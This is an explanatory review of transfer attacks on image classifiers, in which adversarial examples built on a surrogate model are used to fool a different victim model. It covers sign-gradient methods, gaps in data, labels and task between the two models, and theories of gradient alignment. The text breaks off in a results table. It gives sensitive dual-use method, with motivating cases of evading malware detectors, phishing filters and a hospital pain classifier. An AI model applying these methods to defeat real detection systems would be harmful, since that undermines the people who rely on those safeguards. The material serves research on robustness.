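# Transfer attacks when the attacker's model and the target model differ in task and training data

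## What a transfer attack is and what it usually assumes

A transfer attack makes a machine-learning model fail without access to its inner workings. The attacker takes another model that is open to inspection (the surrogate), finds an input that it gets wrong, and submits the same input to the model under attack (the victim). The method relies on the fact, known since 2013, that models with different designs often fail on the same doctored inputs. Most research has used pairs of models that learned the same list of classes from the same training data. Attackers outside a laboratory can rarely arrange such a match, and far fewer researchers have measured how effective the attack remains without it.

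### Adversarial examples

A transfer attack uses an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known case. It starts with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the large ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, identified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues then shifted the pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet classified the result as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

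Such a small change can work because an image has so many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker moves every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. The effect on the output therefore grows with n, even if ε stays the same. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so with an average weight size of 0.01, a shift of 0.007 in each value moves the total by more than 10. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same approach to work.

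The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any input value. Researchers usually write it as a fraction of 255, the maximum colour value of a pixel, and the most common choice is a generous 16/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) presents evidence that the usual test at this budget can overestimate how well attacks transfer, and adds a stress test at 4/255.

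The usual test is also untargeted, so the attack succeeds if the victim outputs any class except the true one. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim outputs a class the attacker chose beforehand, which makes it much harder to transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks and tests them under common conditions. One method, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image during the attack, made the victim VGG-16 misclassify 96.8% of images in the untargeted test. In the targeted test, it produced the chosen class for 27.2% of images, even though it ran for 300 rounds instead of 10.

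### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the victim model, including its weights, and can directly compute which changes to the input will do the most harm. The US standards agency NIST (2025) treats this as a way to test a system against the worst case. White-box results also give an approximate upper limit for transfer attacks, since an attacker using a surrogate model will rarely do better than one with full access to the victim.

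A query-based attack needs no such access. The attacker sends inputs to the victim and adjusts them based on the outputs. In a score-based attack, the victim returns its confidence in each class, which the attacker can use to estimate the missing gradients. In a decision-based attack, it returns only the final label. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. But queries cost money, run into rate limits and may raise suspicion, and sometimes the attacker cannot send any. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, gives the example of someone who writes malware to get past a detector on another person's machine and cannot test it against that detector first.

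A transfer attack suits that situation because the attacker creates the adversarial example entirely on the surrogate. In the pure form, the attacker then has only one attempt, with a single input, against the target model. Some attackers combine transfer with queries, for instance by starting a query-based search from the surrogate's adversarial example.

### The sign-gradient update

Most transfer attacks on images start from the original image *x* with true label *y* and repeat the same four steps a fixed number of times.

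1. Run the current image through the surrogate and compute the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the true label. Then compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose a little.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry in the gradient, plus or minus.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step α in the direction of its sign.
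4. Clip the result: any value that has moved more than ε from the original goes back to the limit, and any value outside the valid colour range goes back inside it.

In symbols, with *f* for the surrogate and *L* for the loss:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y)\right)\right\}$$

Wang and colleagues use ε = 16/255, α = 1.6/255 and ten rounds for untargeted attacks. With these settings, a pixel that starts at 120 ends at 136, the limit, if its sign is positive in every round, and at 126.4 if its sign is positive in seven rounds and negative in three. For a targeted attack, the sign in the formula flips and the chosen class replaces the true one, so each step makes the surrogate more confident in the chosen class.

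The panda picture came from the fast gradient sign method, the one-round version, which uses the whole budget in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack, is the iterative procedure, usually started from a random point within the budget. The "projection" is the clipping in step four. Momentum variants change step two by keeping a running total of past gradients and taking the sign of that total, so that one erratic gradient cannot reverse the direction of the update.

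These differences affect how well adversarial images transfer to other models. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the surrogate is ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters. The plain iterative attack makes ResNet-50 fail on 99.6% of images. The same images cause failure rates of 36.5% on VGG-16, another convolutional network, and 7.5% on ViT, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. Adding momentum raises the rates to 57.9% on VGG-16 and 14.5% on ViT. The one-step attack does worse than the plain iterative attack on the surrogate (49.2%) but better on both victims (54.6% on VGG-16 and 11.9% on ViT). Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the iterative attack's ten rounds of refinement exploit quirks specific to ResNet-50. An adversarial example transfers only to the extent that changes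 that raise the surrogate's loss also raise the victim's, a property known as gradient alignment.

### Measures of success

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of inputs on which the attack makes the victim fail. Some calculate this share over the whole test set. Others include only the inputs that the victim classified correctly before the attack, because the attack can't cause an error that the victim was already making. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) instead reports the drop in accuracy, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports the accuracy that remains under attack, where a lower number means a stronger attack.

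The choice can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an attacker sends the same 1,000 adversarial images to two victim models, and each victim still misclassifies every image it misclassified before the attack.

| | Victim A | Victim B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 900 | 600 |
| Changed from correct to wrong | 360 | 120 |
| Wrong after the attack | 460 | 520 |
| Success rate over all inputs | 46% | 52% |
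| Success rate over inputs first classified correctly | 40% | 20% |
| Drop in accuracy | 36 points | 12 points |

The attack did three times as much damage to victim A as to victim B. Victim B looks more vulnerable over all inputs because that measure includes the errors it made before the attack, which account for most of its failures.

This seems to happen in published figures. Wang and colleagues' formula divides by all adversarial examples. One of their victim models was adversarially trained, meaning that its training included adversarial examples to make it resist them. The plain iterative attack scores 39.7% on this model and 36.5% on undefended VGG-16, so the defended model appears slightly more vulnerable. The strongest method in the same group scores 95.3% on VGG-16 but only 47.6% on the defended model. The most likely explanation is that the defended model misclassifies well over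 a third of these images without any attack, since adversarial training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on clean inputs. The problem grows when surrogate and victim differ in their training data, because the victim may then perform poorly on the test images for reasons unrelated to the attack.

Models that do not output a class need other measures. A segmentation model outputs a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to an object such as a tumour. The Dice score compares the predicted mask *P* with the true mask *G*:

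$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|}$$

The overlap score runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). If both masks cover 100 pixels and share 80 of them, the score is 0.8, and an attack that cuts the shared area to 30 pixels lowers it to 0.3. For speech recognition, the usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. Two wrong words and one missing word in a ten-word sentence give a rate of 30%. The rate can exceed 100% if the model inserts enough extra words.

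### The assumption of shared data

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues is typical of the field in its choice of models and images. The surrogate and its undefended victims are all standard ImageNet classifiers that differ in architecture, and the test set is 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. The benchmark doesn't include transfer between datasets or domains, which the review covers in a few paragraphs near its end. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) describes the same arrangement as the standard black-box setting, where the attacker has no access to the victim's weights or gradients and sends no queries. Its ImageNet analyses draw surrogates and victims from different architecture families but test both on the same dataset. In this setting, the attacker's model has been trained on the same task and data as the victim.

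Suya and colleagues sorted the attacks in their survey by whether the attacker's data overlap with the victim's completely, partly or not at all. Complete overlap was the most explored case. They found no attack in the literature as of 2023 for an attacker who cannot query the victim but has plenty of data from a different source, and they called this kind of setting "perhaps the most relevant practical scenario". An attacker can easily collect similar data from the internet, but cannot easily get a sample from the victim's private training distribution.

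An attacker may be unable to get data like the target's training data. A hospital, for example, trains its model on scans of its own patients, which privacy law keeps from the public, and the scans come from particular machines with particular settings. Suya and colleagues suggest that someone attacking an unknown medical classifier might instead use ImageNet, which consists of everyday photographs.

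In malware detection, the mismatch goes beyond the data. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, point out that this field attracts less of the research than image recognition, even though it has real, financially motivated adversaries, which image recognition mostly lacks. One reason is that a modified program must still run and do its harm. Changing one byte may crash it, while an image remains valid after a slight change to any pixel. There is also no obvious way to judge whether replacing a command to write a file with a command to read one is a small change, so the perturbation budget loses its meaning. Detectors also combine several kinds of input, and a surrogate built on the wrong ones may have little in common with the target.

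Companies that sell access to a model rarely disclose its training data, and their labels may not match those of any public dataset. Google's image-labelling service uses tens of thousands of labels, while the standard ImageNet list has 1,000. If a service returns "carnivore" for a picture that ImageNet labels as a breed of dog, the evaluator has to decide whether that counts as an error. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a test of four commercial cloud platforms, calls this the label inconsistency problem and adapts its success measures to handle it. The transfer attacks in that test performed poorly on average, but some set-ups reached stable success rates, including the old one-step gradient sign method on object recognition.

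A model can still be vulnerable when the attacker does not know its training data. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) examines detectors of images made by diffusion models, a common kind of image generator. The detectors remained highly vulnerable even when the attacker did not know their training data, their detection method, or both. NIST reports that researchers got past Proofpoint's email filter by training their own model and applying what they learned from it to the filter. Criminals often use simpler methods. NIST also cites a study of a commercial phishing detector in which attackers cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

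### How the two models can differ

A data gap is a difference between the examples, or the distributions of examples, on which the surrogate and victim were trained. For example, two classifiers that sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" have a data gap if they were trained on X-rays from different hospitals, even if they are otherwise identical. Szegedy and colleagues tested the mildest form in 2013, in the paper that coined the term "adversarial example". They divided the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two non-overlapping halves and trained models on each. Adversarial examples built on a model trained on one half often defeated models trained on the other. This ruled out memorised images as the explanation, but both halves came from the same source and showed the same ten digits, so the experiment did not test what happens when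 the sources differ.

A label gap is a difference between the lists of classes that the two models can output. For example, two models may learn from the same photographs of dogs, but one sorts them by breed and the other by whether the dog is indoors or outdoors. A label gap causes a problem at the first step of the sign-gradient update, because the surrogate may have no output for the class that the attacker wants to suppress or imitate. Data gaps and label gaps often occur together, and *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) studies attackers who do not know how large either gap is. Papers also tend to use one name for both. *Beyond Boundaries* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses "cross-domain" for an attack built on ImageNet and aimed at a model trained on Oxford 102 Flowers. This attack involves both gaps, because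 the flower pictures come from a different collection and hardly any of the 102 flower categories are ImageNet classes.

When the tasks differ, the two models produce different kinds of output. An image classifier gives one label for a whole picture, while an object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels each box. An adversarial example that changes the classifier's label from "dog" to "cat" may not move the detector's boxes.

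A fine-tuned victim is more closely related to its surrogate. Its owner started from a base model, a pretrained model that anyone can download, and trained it further, often on private data. For example, a clinic might take a public ImageNet classifier and continue training it on several thousand of its own skin photographs. The clinic's model then has a data gap and a label gap with respect to the base model, but the attacker can download the weights it started from. The attacker therefore knows a great deal about the clinic's model despite knowing nothing about the photographs. NIST notes that organisations increasingly rely on pretrained models, either as they are or after fine-tuning.

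## Why a difference between the two models weakens the attack

Differences in training data, labels or task weaken a transfer attack because they make the victim's gradient diverge from the surrogate's. For a small change to the input, a short calculation shows how much weaker the attack becomes. It is harder to explain why some differences cause more divergence than others, and researchers have proposed several explanations that only partly agree.

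### The effect of one step

Let *g_s* be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the image, and *g_v* the gradient of the victim's loss. Each has one entry per input value, whatever the model outputs, so the two remain comparable even if the surrogate names a class and the victim draws a mask. A small change δ raises the victim's loss by approximately the inner product of *g_v* and δ, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The one-step attack moves every input value by ε in the direction of the surrogate's sign, so

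$$\Delta L_v \approx \epsilon\,\langle g_v, \mathrm{sign}(g_s)\rangle \le \epsilon\,\lVert g_v\rVert_1$$

The right-hand side is the white-box maximum. An attacker who knows the signs of the entries in *g_v* can make every product positive, so the sum equals ‖*g_v*‖₁, the total of the entries' absolute values. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived this result for several ways of limiting the perturbation in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*.

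Every sign on which the two models agree adds to the victim's loss, and every disagreement subtracts from it. If all entries have the same size and a share *p* of the signs agree, the attack keeps *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 of its white-box effect. It keeps 80% of the effect when 90% of the signs agree, 20% when 60% agree, and nothing when half agree. If fewer than half agree, the attack makes the victim more confident in the right answer.

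Real gradients have entries of unequal size. For example, a victim with four input values might have the gradient *g_v* = (4, −2, 1, −1) and err once its loss rises by 0.3.

| Surrogate's signs | Rise in the victim's loss | At ε = 0.05 | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+, −, +, −) | 8ε | 0.4, succeeds | 0.8, succeeds |
| (+, +, +, −) | 4ε | 0.2, fails | 0.4, succeeds |
| (+, +, −, +) | 0 | 0, fails | 0, fails |

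The surrogate with signs (+, +, +, −) gets one sign wrong and loses half of the effect. The surrogate with signs (+, +, −, +) gets only one sign right, but that entry makes up half of the total, so the gain and the losses cancel. Signs of (−, −, +, −) would also gain nothing, even though they match the victim's on three of the four values. Agreement therefore matters most on the input values to which the victim is most sensitive.

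A larger budget can make up for a difference between the models only if some of the attack's effect transfers. An attack that retains a share *r* of the white-box effect needs 1/*r* times the white-box budget. If a white-box attack succeeds at 2/255, a transfer attack that retains a quarter of the effect needs 8/255, within the usual limit of 16/255, but one that retains a tenth needs 20/255, which exceeds the limit. If none of the effect transfers, no budget is large enough, at least while the target model's loss stays close to linear.

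A data gap, a label gap and a task gap affect different parts of this formula. A data gap leaves both loss functions unchanged but gives the models different weights, and so different gradients. With a label gap, the attacker may have to compute *g_s* from a substitute for the missing class, such as the class the surrogate predicts. With a task gap, the victim's loss measures something different from the surrogate's. A segmentation model's loss, for example, sums errors over all the pixels of the mask, and its gradient may be large around an object's outline, where a classifier's gradient is small.

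### Vulnerability, alignment and complexity

Demontis and colleagues used this reasoning to identify three factors that determine whether an attack transfers. The first is the victim's vulnerability, which they measured by the size of its input gradients. This sets the white-box maximum and does not depend on the surrogate. If every entry of *g_v* in the example were twice as large, the attack from the surrogate with one wrong sign would succeed at ε = 0.05. A poorly aligned attack can therefore succeed against a very sensitive victim, so a wide gap between the models does not guarantee safety.

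Gradient alignment is the second factor. For attacks that limit the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each input value, the share of the white-box effect that survives is exactly the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$R = \frac{\langle g_s, g_v\rangle}{\lVert g_s\rVert_2\,\lVert g_v\rVert_2}$$

It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

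The third factor is the surrogate's complexity, or how flexibly it can fit its training data. To measure the effect of complexity, Demontis and colleagues retrained a surrogate on fresh samples from the same source and recorded how much its loss at a given point varied. A complex surrogate's loss surface has many local peaks, which move with each new training sample. An attack that reaches one of these peaks on the surrogate may therefore not reach a peak on the victim.

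They tested these ideas on classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines. Each victim learned from 5,900 images and each surrogate from 5,900 others. For each learning algorithm, they compared a complex version with a simpler one, made mostly by strengthening regularisation, a penalty on complexity during training. The simpler versions were harder to attack and made better surrogates. Attacks built on them transferred about as well when the attacker had only a fifth of the surrogate images. Alignment also correlated with how much of the white-box damage survived the transfer. A second experiment, on Android malware, confirmed the main findings, although the attacker could only add features to a program.

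The two training samples always came from the same collection, so these experiments cover only the mildest kind of difference in training data. An attacker also cannot compute the cosine, because it requires the target model's gradient. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing the size of input gradients across different learning algorithms, which limits the measure's usefulness.

### Smoothness and similarity

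In experiments, the simplest surrogates are not the best. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability From Surrogate Training*, studied a puzzle known as "little robustness", in which mild adversarial training makes a model a better surrogate but strong adversarial training makes it worse again. They found the same pattern when they attacked Alibaba's commercial image classifier with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Attacks succeeded 52.2% of the time with ordinary surrogates, 82.6% with mildly adversarially trained ones and 60.0% with strongly trained ones.

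Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall by a trade-off between gradient similarity, the cosine given above, and model smoothness. They measure smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. This eigenvalue is the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction, so a smaller value means a smoother model. On a smooth surrogate, the gradient at the original image still gives the right direction some distance away. Adversarial training with a small budget makes a model much smoother and reduces similarity only slightly. With larger budgets, the model gains little more smoothness and similarity keeps falling.

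Their theory expresses this as a lower limit on the probability of transfer. With smoothness and the other terms held fixed, the limit has the form

$$C - k\sqrt{1 - S}$$

where *C* and *k* are positive and *S* is the lowest cosine between the two gradients over the data. Greater smoothness in the surrogate raises the limit. The formula counts a transfer only if both models classified the image correctly beforehand.

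The relative importance of smoothness and alignment depends on the perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues trained some surrogates with a penalty on large input gradients, which made them much smoother than ordinary ones. Against DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, the smooth surrogates did worse than ordinary surrogates at 4/255 (63.7% versus 70.7%) but better at 8/255 (96.9% versus 93.0%). A short step needs the right initial direction, but a longer step also needs that direction to stay right along the way. Surrogates trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work well after a small shift, were far less smooth than those trained with the gradient penalty but better aligned with most other models, and they reached 88.5% at 4/255.

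The part of this work that bears most directly on data gaps is a conjecture. Zhang and colleagues propose that two models trained on sufficiently different distributions will usually have less similar gradients than two trained on the same one. They tested it by altering the surrogate's training set in four ways:

- Mixup blends two images and their labels.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion.
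- Cutout blanks out a region of the image.
- Label smoothing gives part of each label's weight to the wrong classes.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, all four lowered the surrogate's similarity to an ordinary victim. The average cosine similarity between an ordinary ResNet-18 surrogate and an ordinary VGG-16 victim was 0.141, and training the surrogate with CutMix lowered it to 0.036. Success rates also fell, and a larger perturbation budget did not restore them. Against DenseNet-121, surrogates trained with the heaviest CutMix reached a 34.3% success rate at 16/255, while ordinary surrogates reached about twice that at 4/255.

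These surrogates did poorly at least partly because their training data differed from the victim's. A mixup surrogate had a cosine of only 0.035 with the ordinary victim but 0.160 with a victim also trained on mixup images. An ordinary surrogate had a cosine of 0.038 with the mixup victim, so for mixup, matching the training sets mattered more than using natural images. Matching helped much less with CutMix and label smoothing, where the cosine between two models trained the same way stayed below 0.07.

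Altering the labels reduced similarity more than blanking out part of the image. This suggests that a difference in labels could weaken an attack more than a modest difference in data, but the evidence is indirect because every model still had the same ten classes. The differences in data were also artificial, since the surrogate's and victim's training data always came from the same photographs. Mixup and CutMix also tended to make the CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth, so lower similarity cannot account for the whole drop in success. Real datasets differ in more ways, and testing the conjecture on them requires experiments that vary the data while keeping the architecture fixed.

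### Shared fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses the training data to explain why separately trained networks have similar gradients. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature *f* is useful if the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) over the data is positive, where *y* is the label of image *x*, so the feature tends to agree with the label. It is non-robust if an attacker who stays within the perturbation budget can destroy or reverse that relationship. Training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, including fragile patterns that people cannot see. Two models trained on similar data tend to pick up the same fragile patterns, and an attack that reverses those patterns will fool both.

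Their main experiment tests whether such patterns carry real information. They altered each CIFAR-10 image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. In one version, every class had a fixed substitute, so all the dogs, for instance, might be labelled "cat" while still looking like dogs. A new network trained only on these mislabelled images classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The visible content of the training images would have taught it the wrong classes, so the network must have learned from the invisible changes.

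To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. This fits the idea that transfer depends on both models being able to use the same fragile features, although five architectures are a small sample. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some that do not transfer and from which a new model cannot learn to classify.

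On this account, the effect of a data gap depends on where the fragile patterns come from. Some may belong to the objects, such as the fine texture of fur, and these would appear in any collection of dog photographs. Others may come from a particular camera, scanner or method of image compression. A surrogate trained on another hospital's X-rays would not learn the patterns left by the victim's scanner, so an attack built on that surrogate could not exploit them.

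A label gap can matter even when both models learn from the same photographs, because whether a feature is useful depends on the labels. The texture of a dog's coat helps a model tell breeds apart but is little help in telling whether the dog is indoors. For a task gap, the account implies that attacks should transfer best between tasks that depend on the same cues. A classifier and a segmentation model may both use fur texture to recognise a dog, but the segmentation model also has to find the dog's outline.

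The feature account also offers a different explanation of why a little robustness in the surrogate helps the attack. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that robust features are more universal than non-robust ones, so an attack built on a robust model disturbs features that most other models also use. *Defense That Attacks* reports that adversarially trained surrogates respond to broader, more meaningful parts of the image, while perturbations from ordinary surrogates transfer mainly to closely related architectures. In *The Scissors Effect*, an adversarially trained ImageNet surrogate made four victims with different architectures fail on 76.0% of all images on average, against 44.0% for an ordinary surrogate. An attacker who does not know the victim's training data might therefore do better with a somewhat robust surrogate, but these comparisons varied the architecture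 and kept the data the same.

Two models can rely on the same features but store them differently. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares attacks on pixels with attacks that directly change a network's internal values at one layer. The pixel attacks transferred between image classifiers, while the internal attacks harmed the network they were built on but showed little or no transfer. A plausible reason is that separately trained networks share an input format but not an internal representation. Feature-level attacks may still transfer, because they use the surrogate's internal representation to decide how to change the pixels.

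### Adversarial transfer and knowledge transfer

A model trained for one task can often serve as the starting point for another, which is called knowledge transfer. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, argue that knowledge transfer and attack transfer are correlated, because both depend on how closely one model's outputs can reproduce another's. Their theory does not require the two models to have the same outputs, so it applies directly to models with different labels or tasks.

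In their definition of knowledge transfer, the source model stays fixed and training adds only an affine map *g*, which multiplies the model's outputs by a matrix and adds a constant. If an ImageNet surrogate has 1,000 outputs and a flower classifier has 102, *g* turns each list of 1,000 numbers into a list of 102. Knowledge transfers well if some *g* makes the converted outputs close to the correct ones.

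Liang and colleagues measure adversarial transfer in two ways. The first measure, α₁, is the damage the surrogate's attack does to the victim divided by the damage a white-box attack does with the same budget. In the worked example above, the surrogate with one wrong sign would score 4ε/8ε = 0.5. The second, α₂, is high if the attack moves the two models' outputs in directions that are consistently related across images.

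Both are necessary, as a one-dimensional example from the paper shows. Let the victim compute *x*² and let the surrogate compute *x*² for positive *x* but −*x*² for negative *x*, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The input change that moves one output most also moves the other most, so attacks transfer perfectly and α₁ is 1. But for negative inputs the two outputs move in opposite directions, so α₂ is 0 and no affine map can turn the surrogate into the victim. Successful attacks are therefore not enough to show that two models have learned the same thing.

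The central theorem connects more general versions of these measures to the quantity

$$\min_{g}\,\lVert \nabla f_v - \nabla (g\circ f_s)\rVert$$

where *f_s* and *f_v* are the outputs of the surrogate and the victim, and the distance is an average over the data. It asks how closely the surrogate's gradients can match the victim's after the best possible conversion of its outputs. If the match is close, attacks transfer well. With a further assumption about smoothness, a close match of gradients also implies a close match of the functions themselves, and so good knowledge transfer. The theorem relies on the same small-budget approximation as the one-step formula.

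A label gap matters less when the surrogate's outputs already contain the distinction the victim is trained to make. If the surrogate is trained on dog and cat breeds, adding up its outputs for each animal's breeds is enough to separate dogs from cats, but those outputs may not contain the distinction between indoor and outdoor pictures. ImageNet models are a common starting point for other vision tasks because so much of what they learn carries over, which suggests that they should also be useful surrogates for attacking specialised models built for those tasks. The closest case is a victim fine-tuned from the surrogate, because its gradients differ from the surrogate's only as much as the further training has changed them.

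The experimental evidence for the link is mixed. Liang and colleagues trained surrogates on subsets of CIFAR-10 with different proportions of animals and vehicles, then attacked a victim trained only on vehicles from another dataset. As the surrogate's data went from no similarity to full similarity with the victim's, the surrogate's accuracy after adaptation to the victim's task rose from 45.0% to 81.8%. The attack's relative damage, α₁, rose only from 0.310 to 0.358, and the correlation between α₁ and how poorly knowledge transferred was −0.06. The measure of direction more than doubled, from 0.146 to 0.357. A mismatch in the subject of the photographs hardly reduced the damage, but it made the effect on the victim's outputs less predictable, which would probably matter more in a targeted attack.

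Differences between text datasets had a larger effect. Against a classifier of IMDB film reviews, α₁ was 0.648 for a surrogate trained on Yelp reviews and 0.293 for one trained on AG news articles, yet both surrogates reached about 88% accuracy after adaptation to the IMDB task. Knowledge transfer seems to be a rough guide to which surrogates are promising, but a poor predictor of how much damage their attacks will do.

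### Where first-order reasoning fails

The one-step formula assumes that the victim's gradient stays the same over the distance of the attack. In high dimensions, that distance can be large even when the change is barely visible. For example, changing each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet-sized picture by 16/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, is barely visible but produces a perturbation with an overall length of about 24. Curvature contributes to the loss in proportion to the square of this length, so even slight curvature can make the straight-line estimate very inaccurate. According to Demontis and colleagues, the estimate holds for small perturbations, and for larger ones if the model is linear or has little curvature.

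Small cosines are also easy to misread in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and two random directions in a space of that size usually have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.141 is well above chance. With that degree of alignment, attacks made on Zhang and colleagues' ordinary surrogates fooled VGG-16 71.4% of the time at 8/255. Slight agreement across thousands of input values can add up to a large effect, so a difference between models that removes most of the alignment may still leave enough for an attack.

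When the victim's loss surface is curved, a transfer attack can do more damage than a white-box attack. In some of Demontis and colleagues' experiments on poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, attacks built on a surrogate did more damage than attacks built on the victim itself. They note that others had seen the same with adversarial examples. A white-box attack can get stuck on a small local peak of the victim's loss, while a smoother surrogate leads the attacker past it.

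Local peaks can also explain why fully training a surrogate can make its attacks transfer less well. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) built attacks from copies of their surrogates saved throughout training. Copies from partway through, whose loss surfaces had less curvature and fewer local peaks, transferred best. With a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, attacks from a partly trained ResNet-18 reduced the GoogLeNet victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5.6%, compared with 26.6% for attacks from the fully trained version. The benefit was smaller on ImageNet and largely disappeared when the surrogate was MobileNetV2, a compact network.

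Some target models, such as random forests, have no gradient to compare. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, so its output changes in jumps. Attacks built on other models still fooled the random forests that Demontis and colleagues trained on handwritten digits. One tree chose between eight and nine by checking whether a single pixel was brighter than 0.002, so an attack that raised the pixel from 0 to 0.028 changed the answer.

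The mismatch between the models can also grow over an attack with many steps, because each step uses the gradient at a new point. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes the surrogate's gradient as a mixture of a component shared with other models and one specific to the surrogate. Repeated sign steps let the specific component build up. The sign rule makes this worse because a tiny gradient entry specific to the surrogate changes the input as much as a large entry that both models share. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) adds that an attack tends to drift away from the region where natural images lie. Models are likely to agree within that region because they were trained on images there, but their decision boundaries can differ widely outside it. The gradients of two models trained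 on slightly different data could therefore start out well aligned and diverge as the attack proceeds.

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) relates transfer to how flat the surrogate's loss is around the finished adversarial example. Cosines measured on unmodified images, including the 0.141 of Zhang and colleagues, may therefore miss part of how a difference between the models affects an attack of ten or more steps.

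## Different training examples and different class lists

A data gap (different training examples) can occur alone or together with a label gap (different classes), which may be partial or complete. If the victim sorts photographs into dogs, cats and ships, there are three cases:

- The classes match but the examples differ. The surrogate also sorts images into dogs, cats and ships, but it learned from other photographs.
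- Some classes match. The surrogate sorts images into dogs, cats and lorries.
- No class matches. The surrogate sorts images into horses, birds and lorries.

An untargeted attack is possible in every case, but in the last one the surrogate has no output matching the class chosen for a targeted attack.

When two models have the same classes, attacks often transfer between them even if their training examples differ. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, every detector classifies images as real or generated, and each was trained on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 5,000 images from one of four image generators. At a budget of 8/255, attacks built on a detector for one generator almost always fooled the detectors for the others. The paper's explanation is that the detectors must have learned similar decision boundaries, because they also detect images from generators missing from their training data. However,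 half of each training set came from the same source, ImageNet.

### The overlap experiments

Richards and colleagues varied which training examples and which classes the two models shared, both at the same time. One of their motivating cases is a hospital model that judges pain from patients' faces. A patient seeking drugs might want to fool the model but cannot query it. The patient is also unlikely to know the model's classes, because medicine has several competing ways of classifying pain.

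In this threat model, the attacker can send altered inputs to the victim but sees no response, direct or indirect. The attacker does not know the victim's training data or exact class list, and trains a surrogate on independently collected data. The attacker gets only one attempt, because a failed attack would alert the defender, and the attack must reach some minimum success rate to be worthwhile.

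Richards and colleagues gave each model half of a dataset's images and half of its classes to keep other factors constant. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, every model therefore had 50 classes, regardless of how many it shared with the other model. Within the shared classes, the two models had 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their training images in common. Combining five levels of class overlap with five levels of image overlap gave 25 settings. Richards and colleagues trained five surrogate-victim pairs for each setting, each with new random draws, for a total of 250 models on CIFAR-100 alone.

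The attack was PGD with ε = 0.3 and 1,000 rounds. The surrogate and victim always had the same architecture, a version of ResNet suited to the dataset. The measure of success was the drop in the victim's accuracy on test images from the shared classes. If success rose with both kinds of overlap, as one would expect, every correlation in this table would be positive.

| Dataset | Correlation of success with shared classes | Correlation of success with shared data |
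|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 ImageNet classes) | 0.22 | 0.82 |

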